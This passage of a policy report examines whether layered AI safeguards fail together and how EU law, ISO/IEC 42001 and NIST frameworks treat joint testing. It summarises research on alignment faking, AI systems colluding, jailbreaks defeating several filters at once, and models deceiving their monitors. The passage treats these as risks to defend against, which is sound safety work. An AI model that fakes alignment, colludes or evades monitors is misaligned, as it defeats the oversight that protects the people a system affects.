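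Ghanem expects more from tools that are not language models, such as analysers that scan code for known kinds of flaw, or mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification. These don't share a language model's tendencies, but they cover only certain flaws and cannot detect that the specification itself is wrong. Human reviewers may bring a different perspective, but Ghanem suspects that they lose some of it if they see the model's verdict before forming their own. If so, the order of steps in an approval screen would cause correlated failures, but this hypothesis is also untested.

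### Do alignment techniques share failure modes?

Developers also use alignment techniques, which try to make the model itself behave well. Most of these work during training and do not judge individual actions, so they are not safeguards in the sense used here. But developers combine them for the same reason, and Dung and Mai (October 2025) examine whether seven of them could fail under the same conditions.

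Three of the techniques fit easily into current training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, RLAIF uses ratings from another AI, and weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model. In debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Representation engineering finds and adjusts the activity inside a model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict things without pursuing goals. In iterated amplification, a person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs and trains a stronger one on the combined result.

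The table shows which techniques Dung and Mai rate as prone to each of seven failure modes.

| Failure mode | Prone | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost or the loss of performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| The model learns early in training to fake good behaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
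| AI systems collude with each other | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on one narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

The three techniques that are cheapest to adopt overlap the most. RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation have identical ratings, and RLHF differs from them only because it involves no second AI to collude with. Debate and representation engineering share just one failure mode, the last in the table. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them, although it is not yet known whether debate works in practice.

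The ratings come from conceptual analysis, not experiments. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and some ratings are doubtful even by their own account. For instance, their table rates iterated amplification as not prone to deception or collusion, but they write that it may be prone to both. The yes-or-no ratings also don't give the probability of failure. Two techniques could share a failure mode that almost never occurs, or share none of the seven and still fail together for another reason. The analysis is more useful for choosing which combinations to test than for estimating how much protection they give.

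### What nobody has measured yet

The evidence that safeguards fail together is strongest for two general-purpose language models that do the same job, even if they come from different makers. A pattern list with a language-model filter is the only kind of pair here that looked nearly independent, mainly on cases that the list's developers already knew. Yang did not test human reviewers or filter models trained specifically for safety. Its only rule-based safeguards were text patterns, so it did not cover others, such as limits on what an agent has permission to do. These untested safeguards are common, and developers include them in a stack largely because they assume the safeguards fail differently.

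Yang found only one earlier study of correlated failure inside a stack of AI defences. In it, Alotaibi, Ahmed and two colleagues examined seven defences around a single language model. Their work shows that testing defences separately, testing them on shared inputs and testing the assembled system can give three different answers.

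## What does the EU AI Act require providers to show?

The EU AI Act requires companies to test high-risk AI systems and to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. It does not specify whether they must test their safeguards separately or together, although the two methods can give very different results. A company could therefore read the Act as requiring evidence of how well its safeguards work together, or as letting it choose which method to use.

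These duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. High-risk systems are either AI for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and running critical infrastructure, or AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

### The residual risk test

Article 9, in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, requires providers to run a risk management process throughout a system's life. They must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, and adopt measures against them. They must also consider what they learn from monitoring the system after sale.

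Article 9(5) requires these measures to leave a residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable". Article 9(8) requires testing before the system goes on the market, using metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" fixed in advance.

Suppose a provider's system for ranking emergency calls wrongly downgrades 1,000 urgent calls a year. A keyword rule and a human dispatcher each catch 90% of these errors when the provider tests them alone. The provider allows at most 20 errors a year to get past both. If it multiplies the two miss rates, it expects 10 and concludes that the risk is acceptable. But if the misses correlate at ρ = 0.5, which separate tests would not reveal, about 55 errors get past both safeguards and the system fails the provider's own threshold.

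### Does Article 9 require a joint test?

Article 9 can be read as requiring a joint test because residual risk, as explained earlier, depends on how often all the safeguards miss the same case. Article 9 also requires the provider to test the AI system, and testing the safeguards one at a time arguably does not test the system as a whole. Shared failures are hard to dismiss as unforeseeable, since engineers have been measuring them in software since the 1980s. The provider would not need to analyse correlations, because it could run the complete system on harmful cases with every safeguard switched on and count how many get through.

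Article 9(4) requires providers to consider the "possible interaction resulting from the combined application" of the Act's legal requirements, such as those on data quality, logging, human oversight and robustness. A provider could comply by checking that a measure taken for one requirement doesn't undermine another. But human oversight and robustness both call for safeguards, so one could argue that a reviewer who simply accepts a filter's decision is an interaction of this kind. The wording allows that reading but doesn't require it.

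The opposite reading relies on what the Act leaves out. Its requirements for high-risk systems do not mention shared failures, independence between safeguards or joint miss rates. Article 9(5) does not specify who judges whether the risk is acceptable. For most systems that will be the provider, who will usually choose the metrics and thresholds too. A provider could set one threshold for the system's accuracy and another for each filter's miss rate, meet them all, and never measure the filters together.

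Article 9(3) also limits the duty to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A provider might argue that it therefore has no duty to address a blind spot shared by all available language models, but that argument would be weak if a different kind of safeguard, such as a permission limit, could cover the gap.

A provider must finish testing before sale, but the people who oversee the system often work for the customer. If the provider tests its filters with its own trained reviewers, the results may not hold for a customer's overworked staff.

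The legal paper *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* argues that the Act's duties should match the severity and uncertainty of the risk, and proposes tests for what counts as appropriate, state-of-the-art mitigation. Regulators who took this approach could require evidence on whether safeguards fail together when such a failure might kill someone, and accept less evidence when the harm would be minor.

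The first reading better explains what residual risk means, because a figure that assumes independence without checking it may be wrong by a factor of five, as in the emergency-call example. The second probably better predicts what providers will do, because a provider can work through every paragraph of Article 9 without running a joint test, and in most cases no outsider has to approve the result before sale.

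### Redundancy, failure modes and "reliably prevent"

Article 15 accepts redundancy as a way to achieve robustness, but that redundancy need not protect against shared failures. For example, a backup server running the same model would keep the service going after a hardware fault but would repeat the model's mistakes.

Article 15 deals with one way errors can reinforce each other. If a system keeps learning after sale, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later decisions. The article also calls, where appropriate, for measures against tampering with pre-trained components. Two filters built on the same tampered model could fail together, so a provider has some reason to find out which components its safeguards share. But the only performance figures Article 15 requires in the instructions for use are the system's accuracy levels and metrics, so customers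 may never see how often its safeguards fail.

The European Union's July 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, added an explicit duty to share information about failure modes. When one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk system, the original provider must disclose "known limitations and failure modes" and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use. Suppliers of models and other components must also agree in writing with the provider on what information and technical access it needs, with an exception for some open-source components. This information could reveal that two filters depend on the same model, but it would not show how often they miss the same cases.

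The amended Act comes closest to an explicit joint test in a prohibition outside the high-risk rules. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not supply AI systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, unless the systems have reasonable and adequate safeguards "to reliably prevent" this. An explanatory recital lists safeguards such as refusal training, prompt guardrails and content filters. Under the recital, such measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material being generated.

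That is a test of outcomes, so a provider whose five filters all miss the same reworded request would struggle to pass it, however well it had documented each filter. But the amendment sets no maximum miss rate or test method, so companies and regulators will have to work out what counts as a demonstration.

### What goes into the file

Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system, a set of procedures for keeping their work in line with the Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 17* text, they must document it through "written policies, procedures and instructions" covering areas such as design control, quality assurance and testing. This documentation is mostly evidence that controls exist.

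The technical documentation goes further. The European Commission's *Annex IV* text lists its minimum contents, which include:

- the metrics, test logs and all signed test reports
- any third-party pre-trained models and how the provider used them
- an explanation of how the software components feed into each other
- an assessment of the human oversight measures
- the reasons why the performance metrics suit the system
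- a detailed description of the risk management system.

Annex IV does not require a provider to test its safeguards on the same cases, and it has no entry for shared failures, so a file can be complete without any evidence of how often safeguards fail together. A careful reader might still notice that two filters use the same underlying model, and could calculate how often both miss the same case if the logs recorded each filter's verdict on the same cases. Smaller companies may also supply the information on a simplified form, which outside assessors must accept.

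### Who checks it

The European Commission's *Article 43* text assigns seven of the eight listed areas to internal control, in which the provider assesses its own compliance. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, a law firm's copy of the rules, sets out the steps, which do not themselves require new tests. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its technical documentation, and checks that its design and development process matches that documentation.

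The eighth area is biometrics, such as remote face identification and emotion recognition. Here a provider may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards (European standards written at the Commission's request) or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to assess such systems. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority does the assessment instead. VDE's *Conformity assessment of high‑risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026) gives an overview of these routes.

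| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, harmonised standards fully applied | Provider or notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, other cases | Notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Depends on the law for that product | 2 August 2028 |

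A notified body also works largely from documents. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII* procedure, it examines the technical documentation and the quality management system, and keeps the quality management system under surveillance afterwards. It may ask for more evidence or further tests, and it must run tests itself if the provider's are not good enough. A notified body that suspected a shared weakness could insist on a joint test. But the Act does not require it to look for shared weaknesses, and a body that works through Annex IV item by item would have no particular reason to ask for a joint test.

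For AI in regulated products, the law on that product determines whether an outside body takes part in the assessment. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, a manufacturer may use that option for a high-risk system only if it has also applied standards or Commission specifications covering all the AI Act's high-risk requirements.

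Regulators can look more closely once a system is on the market. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises many systems that run on the provider's own general-purpose model. It can inspect a company's premises, appoint independent experts and order the company to give access to its system. It could use these powers to commission a joint test, most likely after something had already gone wrong.

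EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties mainly because the standards and the national authorities were not ready. Systems already on the market when the new dates arrive stay exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of the same type and model, so a hiring tool first sold in 2026 could stay on sale for years without its provider having to produce any of this evidence. Providers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

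### What the European standards add

Much of the evidence providers collect will probably depend on standards, because following a harmonised standard can shift the burden of proof. According to the European Commission's guidance on AI standards, a system that complies with one has a presumption of conformity, so the authorities have to prove that it breaks the law. The presumption applies only after the Commission has checked the standard against the Act and cited it in the EU's Official Journal.

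The first standard written for the Act, EN 18286, appeared in the summer of 2026. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, an announcement from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, presents it as a framework for the quality management system that Article 17 requires. The Commission had asked for a new standard because the aims and definitions of the existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, do not match those of the Act. The law firm CMS says in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* that the draft turns Article 17 into controls that organisations "can implement and audit".

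CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for EN 18286, includes part of the October 2025 draft. The draft defines verification as confirming with objective evidence, which may come from tests or document review, that something meets its requirements. For risks to fundamental rights, it suggests testing risk controls in real-world conditions and having independent experts review them. This would provide evidence of whether the controls work and some organisational independence. Common-cause failure does not appear in the draft's list of defined terms or its clause headings, though the published version may differ.

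In June 2026, shortly before publication, the catalogue still marked EN 18286 as "Not Harmonized", so the Official Journal had not cited it by then. A citation would have limited effect on the question of shared failures, because the standard mainly supports Article 17. Following it would not by itself create a presumption that the provider had met the residual risk test in Article 9.

EN 18228, on risk management, matters more for that test, but the same catalogue entry lists it as under development. CEN-CENELEC describes EN 18286 as the first published standard for the Act, which implies that EN 18228 had not yet been published, so the Official Journal had no published version to cite.

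VDE's *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026) outlines the planned process, including an order of measures that starts with safe design. VDE writes that Article 9 itself sets no such order. That is doubtful, because Article 9(5) first lists eliminating or reducing risks through design, then mitigating those the provider cannot eliminate, and finally information and training.

This order can reduce a system's dependence on safeguards that fail together. If a provider removes an AI agent's permission to delete a database, the agent cannot delete it even when every filter misses the command. But the order does not help a provider tell whether two protective measures, such as filters, miss the same cases. VDE's outline covers testing and an assessment of overall residual risk but does not mention common-cause failure. If the final standard required providers to base that assessment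 on a test of all the safeguards together, it would largely settle the disagreement over Article 9 for providers that chose to follow the standard.

### General-purpose models

Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their own systems. Providers of the most advanced models must manage "systemic" risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, or people losing control of the model. They can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the part of the code that covers these risks. The code's drafters assumed that this part would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

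Measure 4.1 of the Code requires a provider to set and justify criteria for acceptable risk. For each main risk, the provider defines measurable tiers based on what the model can do, and may also include estimates of the risk itself. It must then apply a safety margin that allows for uncertainty, including the possibility that someone or something will circumvent, deactivate or subvert the mitigations. A sensible margin would account for shared failures, since a single jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions) may defeat several safeguards at once. But Measure 4.1 gives no method for calculating the margin.

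Under Measure 5.1, mitigations must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The examples include filtering training data, filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse requests, limiting access to vetted users, and defending against a model's ability to subvert its other mitigations. The last of these addresses one cause of failure that safeguards can share, because a model able to deceive both its monitor and its output filter would defeat both.

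None of the Code's commitments or measures explicitly requires providers to test mitigations together. The nearest requirement is Measure 7.3, which covers the model report that a provider normally has to give the AI Office by the time it releases the model. The report must compare the risk with mitigations in place against the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full capabilities. If the provider measured both, the difference would show how much the mitigations together reduce the risk. But the Code also accepts qualitative risk estimates, such as "moderate" or "critical", so a provider could make the comparison without measuring how often all the mitigations fail at once.

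The report must also explain why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. A provider that relied on two filters failing independently ought to list evidence of shared failures among those conditions. If such evidence appeared, the provider would have to update its report. This could work well, but only if the provider states that it assumed the filters fail independently.

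The Code requires the report to include any available reports from outside evaluators or explain why none took part. It defines the evaluators' independence in organisational terms, meaning that they do not depend on the provider financially, operationally or for management. After release, providers must generally give some of these evaluators access to both the most capable version on the market and the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations. Evaluators could compare the two versions to measure what the mitigations block in combination, but the Code does not require them to.

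A provider's analysis of what caused a serious incident must cover any mitigations that failed or were circumvented. Since an incident means that every mitigation meant to stop it has failed, incident reports could, over time, show which mitigations tend to fail together.

The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The Omnibus did not postpone them, so regulators may scrutinize model reports more than a year before the high-risk duties begin.

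### Which level of evidence is enough?

The Act requires providers to show that safeguards are present, and the written procedures and technical file set out in detail what this evidence must cover. The Act only partly requires evidence of how well each safeguard works on its own. Providers of high-risk systems must test the systems against thresholds and keep the results, but they do not have to report a miss rate for each safeguard.

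A duty to show how well safeguards work together can only be inferred from the Act. The residual risk test makes little sense without such evidence when a system depends on several safeguards, and the ban on certain sexual imagery comes close to requiring it for one kind of harm. Yet a provider of a high-risk system could leave it out and still have a complete file. The Commission could narrow this gap without new legislation, because the Act already requires it to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. Until the Commission or a court settles the point, a provider that simply multiplies its safeguards' separate miss rates will probably pass its own assessment.

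## What do ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI RMF measure?

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, and the NIST AI RMF describes what good AI risk management should achieve. Any organisation can adopt either one, including for AI systems that the EU AI Act does not classify as high-risk. Both call for evidence that controls work, but neither explicitly requires an organisation to find out how often all of a system's safeguards miss the same case.

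### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation directs its AI work. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which follow the same outline as ISO's other management standards:

- Clause 4: decide what the management system covers
- Clause 5: commit senior management, write an AI policy and assign roles
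- Clause 6: assess risks, plan how to treat them and set objectives
- Clause 7: provide people, skills and documentation
- Clause 8: carry out the plans
- Clause 9: measure performance, run internal audits and review the results
- Clause 10: correct failures and improve.

Clause 6 largely determines which safeguards an organisation will have. The organisation identifies its AI risks, estimates their likelihood and consequences, and chooses controls to treat them. It then checks those controls against the reference list in Annex A to make sure it has not overlooked a necessary one. Management must approve the plan and accept the residual risk.

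Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 contains 38 controls under nine headings, such as policies, impact assessment, data and suppliers. The largest group, with nine controls, covers the life cycle of an AI system. Most of the 38 call for a policy, a process, a role or a record. None is an output filter or a permission limit, so an organisation has to add such safeguards based on its own risk assessment. One control requires the organisation to define and document how it will verify and validate its AI systems, but leaves the choice of tests to the organisation.

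### The Statement of Applicability

The organisation records its choices in a Statement of Applicability. The statement lists every Annex A control and gives a reason for including or excluding it, according to *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls*, a guide from the compliance-software company SureCloud. For example, a control that is critical for a financial firm's credit models may be out of scope for a team that uses AI only to search internal documents.

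Some companies publish their statements of applicability. SAP's *ISO 42001 Statement of Applicability* outlines the controls and policies SAP has implemented in its AI management system and supporting operations, and compares them with Annex A. This gives customers evidence of which controls SAP has in place.

Each entry in Aona's *ISO 42001 Statement of Applicability Template* has fields for whether the control applies, the justification, the status, the evidence and the owner. One sample entry, on logging, has the status "In progress" and lists the security operations manager as owner. The evidence is that logging already works for a customer chatbot, with a reference number for the log store, and is scheduled for two internal assistants. Aona advises that an unfinished control is not a failure, because auditors prefer a credible plan to a claim that everything is complete.

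The firm from the start of this report, with its five similar filters, could add five such entries, all accurate. Each entry describes one control, but a shared failure occurs when several controls fail on the same case. The firm could mention shared failures in the evidence field, but the form doesn't prompt it to.

### Is the standard just a checklist?

ISO/IEC 42001 is better designed than a simple checklist. *ISO 42001 Controls* (Jain, 2026) describes Annex A as a catalogue from which organisations choose controls based on their risk and impact assessments. The standard also contains three requirements that an auditor could use to question an organisation's reliance on several similar filters.

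Clause 6 requires a risk assessment process that can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". Suppose the five-filter firm lowers a risk's likelihood rating by one step for each filter. It would rate a dangerous command as very unlikely to get through, even if all five filters miss the same commands. An auditor who knew about shared failures could reasonably ask whether that method produces valid results.

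Clause 8 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to verify that its risk treatment plan is effective and to revise any treatments that are ineffective. If the plan relies on five filters, the most direct way to verify it is to run all five on the same harmful cases. Clause 9 requires the organisation to evaluate how well the whole management system performs.

However, the organisation decides what to measure, how and when. The standard does not clearly rule out testing each filter separately, finding that each one meets its target, and concluding that the plan works.

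Auditing practice may also make the standard more like a checklist. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that most Annex A controls apply to most organisations and that auditors assess organisations mainly through the Statement of Applicability. SureCloud warns that excluding a control without a credible reason leads to an audit finding. An organisation may therefore find it easier to include a marginal control than to defend leaving it out. However, both accounts are advice for companies seeking certification, not studies of what auditors do.

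### From first audit to certificate

An organisation that wants a certificate hires a certification body, which audits it in two stages. In stage 1 of the five-filter firm's audit, the auditor would mainly read documents, including the AI policy, the risk assessment and the Statement of Applicability, to decide whether the firm is ready for the full audit.

In stage 2, the auditor checks whether the firm does what its documents describe by interviewing staff, sampling records and following some controls from the statement into daily work. If the firm has promised to test each filter every quarter but has no report for the spring, the auditor will record a nonconformity (a failure to meet a requirement). The same should happen if a report shows that a filter missed 30% of harmful commands against a target of 10%, and the firm did nothing about it. But if every filter meets its own target and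 the firm has never tested them on the same cases, the auditor has no specific requirement to cite. The auditor could still challenge the firm under the broader requirements for valid assessment and effective treatment, but would have to argue that the firm had failed to meet them.

The certificate lasts three years. The certification body returns at least once a year for a surveillance audit, which covers only part of the system, and carries out a fuller audit before renewing the certificate.

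For a company that depends mainly on human oversight, the Cloud Security Alliance expects auditors to ask first for documented review procedures, escalation paths and records of when people overrode the AI. Override records are some evidence that reviewers catch harmful decisions, but they don't show what share the reviewers miss. If reviewers corrected 40 decisions in a year, the AI may have made 41 harmful decisions or 4,000. The auditor would also need an estimate of how many the reviewers missed, for example from a test with planted errors.

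ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for certification bodies, including what auditors need to know about AI and how much time an audit should take. The general rules for certifying management systems already tie audit time to factors such as the client's size, number of sites and complexity, and ISO/IEC 42006 adapts these rules to AI. An auditor with more expertise and time is more likely to notice that five filters run on the same model. However, measuring how often all five miss the same input requires testing the product, which is not normally part of a management system audit.

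### What the certificate attests

A certificate attests that, within a stated scope, the organisation has a management system that meets the standard and works. A certified firm should have someone responsible for each filter, a record of which version is running and a process for responding to failures. These controls make the firm more likely to fix a known weakness. A later section examines whether certified organisations cause less harm.

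Certification does not establish that a particular AI system is safe or measure how much harm gets past its safeguards. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems, clients may not put the certification mark on a product or use it in a way that could be taken as a claim about the product. One certified firm's safeguards could therefore let through 1% of harmful commands and another's 20%, provided that each firm had assessed its risks, accepted the remaining risk and followed its own procedures.

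The 2024 brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, criticises this focus on the organisation. It finds that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations using AI, while the Act concerns the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. The difference affects which residual risks seem acceptable. An employer may lose almost nothing if its hiring system wrongly rejects one applicant in a thousand, but that applicant can miss out on a job.

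The criticism applies only partly to ISO/IEC 42001, which also requires organisations to assess how their AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society, and to consider the results in their risk assessment. But the organisation's management still decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and the people who bear it need not have any say.

In its brief, the Joint Research Centre wanted European standards to focus on AI systems as products, from the first design to use on the market. It said providers should show through testing, with suitable metrics and thresholds, that their risk mitigation measures are effective, and should involve real people in tests of human oversight where necessary. Organisations already collect evidence that their measures exist, and these tests would add evidence that the measures work. However, the brief does not specify whether providers should test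 the measures separately or together, so a standard-setter could follow this advice and still accept a separate miss rate for each measure.

### What the NIST AI RMF asks for

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has four functions:

- **Govern**: set up the policies, responsibilities and culture that risk management needs.
- **Map**: establish what the system is for, who it could affect and what could go wrong.
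- **Measure**: analyse, test and track the risks.
- **Manage**: decide which risks to treat, act on them and respond to incidents.

NIST divides these functions into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory briefly describes an outcome, such as a documented process or a tested property of the system.

Several outcomes in the NIST AI RMF concern evidence about safeguards. Measure 1.2 calls for regular assessment of the "effectiveness of existing controls". An organisation could assess one control at a time, so this outcome calls at least for evidence that each control is effective. Measure 1.3 calls for regular assessments to involve "independent assessors", or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. This independence is organisational, and an outside assessor could still test each filter separately. Map 4.2 calls for organisations to identify and document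 the risk controls for a system's components, including AI from other companies. A careful record could reveal that two filters use the same model.

Measure 2.6 comes closest to recommending joint evidence. It calls for organizations to demonstrate that the system is safe and that "its residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". Like the AI Act's residual risk test, this implies joint evidence when a system relies on several safeguards, but the framework does not set a tolerance or explain how to calculate residual risk.

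Manage 1.4 calls for organisations to document residual risks, defined as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Under this definition, an organisation could classify a risk as mitigated and leave it out of the sum even if its two filters together miss 5.5% of harmful requests. A more sensible reading would include the part of each risk that remains after mitigation.

NIST's generative AI profile, issued in July 2024, applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It covers 12 risks, including dangerous content, data privacy and information security, and suggests actions for each. It recognises correlated failure in its warning about "algorithmic monocultures", in which many organisations rely on the same model and become vulnerable to the same errors. For example, several employers' hiring tools might all reject the same applicants. The same reasoning applies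 to several filters in one system, but NIST presents it as a risk across organisations.

The profile also suggests regularly checking whether people can circumvent a system's safety measures. These checks can provide some evidence of how well the safeguards work together if testers leave them all switched on. To estimate how often all the safeguards miss the same case, testers would also have to try a representative set of cases and report how many got through.

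### From outcomes to a coverage table

The AI RMF is voluntary and has no certificate, and NIST warns that the framework's actions are not a checklist. Yet its 72 numbered outcomes fit easily into a spreadsheet. NIST itself publishes crosswalks that match parts of the framework with items in other documents. A Treasury-backed framework for US financial firms, examined in the next section, has 230 control objectives. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* does similar matching for ISO/IEC 42001, comparing the standard with a large catalogue of controls and classifying each pair of items as, for example, equal, overlapping or unrelated.

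Such tables save work for a company that must follow several frameworks. They show where two requirements overlap, but not how much protection a control gives. They can also hide the fact that some requirements matter more than others. A company that covers every subcategory except Measure 2.6 could report 99% coverage (71 of 72) without having shown that its system is safe.

Voluntary guidance may also acquire some legal weight. In *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the law firm Crowell & Moring expects that a related draft, the Cyber AI Profile, could become a de facto benchmark when regulators, federal agencies or plaintiffs assess whether a company was diligent about cybersecurity. If courts treated the AI RMF the same way, companies would have another reason to document that they had covered every item.

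NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still describes version 1.0 as under revision, and no version 2.0 had appeared by May 2026, according to *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile*, an unsigned entry in an online index. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, but those deletions would not change how organisations measure their safeguards. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on AI in critical infrastructure. Some operators in that field have long analysed shared failures in physical equipment, so the profile would be a natural place to introduce that kind of analysis.

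### Diversity as one more control

NIST has already written controls that address shared failures, but they are in its general security catalogue, SP 800-53. US federal agencies choose from the catalogue's baselines, which are ready-made sets of controls for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. Agencies can then adapt the baseline they chose, and an overlay makes further adjustments for a particular kind of system.

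NIST's catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, contains four relevant items. Each leaves blanks for the organisation to fill in, such as which components the item covers. For each item, the table gives an example of safeguards that could meet it but still fail together.

| Item | What it requires | How safeguards could still fail together |
|---|---|---|
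| Defence in depth, PL-8(1) | Place chosen controls at chosen layers and make them reinforce each other | Similar language-model filters check the input, the output and the agent's actions |
| Supplier diversity, PL-8(2) | Obtain chosen controls from different suppliers | Two vendors build their filters on the same model |
| Heterogeneity, SC-29 | Use diverse technologies for chosen components | The servers differ, but the filters are identical |
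| Design diversity, SA-17(9) | Use different designs for chosen critical components | Two differently designed filters find the same cases hard |

The catalogue's explanations are better than these loopholes suggest. For supplier diversity, NIST gives the example of using different antivirus vendors. They update their products at different times and prioritise different threats, so at least one product is more likely to catch a given piece of malware. For heterogeneity, NIST writes that diverse technology "protects against common mode failures", another name for common-cause failures. It also warns that diversity adds complexity, which can lead to mistakes and unauthorised configurations. A second kind of filter could therefore introduce new failures.

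myctrl.tools' *SA-17(9) Design Diversity* page reproduces NIST's guidance, in which several developers receive the same specification and each builds a variant. This closely resembles N-version programming, the method Knight and Leveson tested. Their programs would have met NIST's description, yet they failed together far more often than chance would predict.

### Do the AI overlays select these controls?

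NIST is writing overlays for AI. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* page lists five proposed use cases, including language-model assistants, single agents and groups of agents. The name dates from October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

The newest draft on that page, a January 2026 outline (NIST, 2026), covers only predictive AI, such as systems that forecast machine breakdowns or screen job applicants. It works through 11 controls and proposes 48 more. Several of the 59 are safeguards or call for them, such as minimal access rights, input validation, output filtering and fail-safe procedures. The 59 controls include none of the four diversity items.

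The baselines do not include the diversity items either. The outline assumes that an organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline, and NIST's tables put none of the four items in the low, moderate or high baseline. CSF Tools' *SC-29* page shows that the baselines for operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment, also omit heterogeneity. FedRAMP's *Planning (PL)* page lists neither defence in depth nor supplier diversity in any baseline of the US government's programme for authorising cloud services. Organisations can still add these controls, and NIST encourages them to supplement a baseline when their risks call for more.

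NIST may still add diversity controls for AI. It calls the outline's list incomplete and has asked for comments on gaps, including ideas for new controls. It has not yet published the overlays for language models and agents, where stacks of filters are more relevant. NIST had planned to release the first formal drafts by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, which ended in June, and to finish the series in 2027.

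Adding the four items would help, but probably not much if assessors treated them like any other control. An assessor can check supplier diversity by reading two invoices, but filters from different makers still missed many of the same actions in Yang's tests. The invoices would show that the control is present, but not whether the filters fail independently.

The outline proposes some controls that could produce better evidence, such as penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system. If they attack the complete system with its defences running, each successful attack shows that the defences failed together. But they usually look for any way in, so their results don't show what share of harmful cases would get through.

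Under another item, on quality metrics, organisations are expected not to deploy a model until it meets metrics they have defined. NIST's examples concern the model, its training data and its resilience against known attacks. An agency could also define a maximum joint miss rate for the model with all its safeguards in place. It could then check the result against that target, and use whatever mix of suppliers and designs worked best to meet it.

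### How each one rates

The table rates the three approaches by the kinds of evidence they call for. The overlays are still drafts, so their ratings could change.

| | Presence | Individual effectiveness | Joint effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Required, and certification auditors check it | Partly required, because the organisation must verify its risk treatment but chooses the method | Not explicitly required |
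| NIST AI RMF | Recommended | Recommended | Implied by the residual risk outcome, but without a method or threshold |
| SP 800-53 overlays for AI | The main content | Partly covered by quality metrics and testing | Possible through penetration testing, but without a miss rate |

The AI RMF comes closest to recommending evidence of how safeguards perform together, but it does not require an outsider to check the result. Outside auditors assess organisations that seek ISO/IEC 42001 certification, but they mostly check measurements that the organisation chose itself.

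A customer could combine the strengths of both documents as they stand. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to set objectives, make them measurable where practicable and monitor them, so a customer could require a certified supplier to adopt a maximum joint miss rate as an objective. The supplier would then have to measure that rate, and its certification auditor would have grounds to record a nonconformity if it did not.

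## What do bank and insurance supervisors ask for?

Bank and insurance supervisors were checking statistical models long before AI compliance frameworks existed. They want to know whether a model's predictions come true, because a bank that misjudges its borrowers can fail. US bank regulators have also warned since 2011 that several models can go wrong at once for a shared reason, but their April 2026 revision of that guidance leaves out generative AI. Some insurance supervisors go further on unfair discrimination and expect insurers to measure the outcomes of their decisions for different groups.

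### Effective challenge

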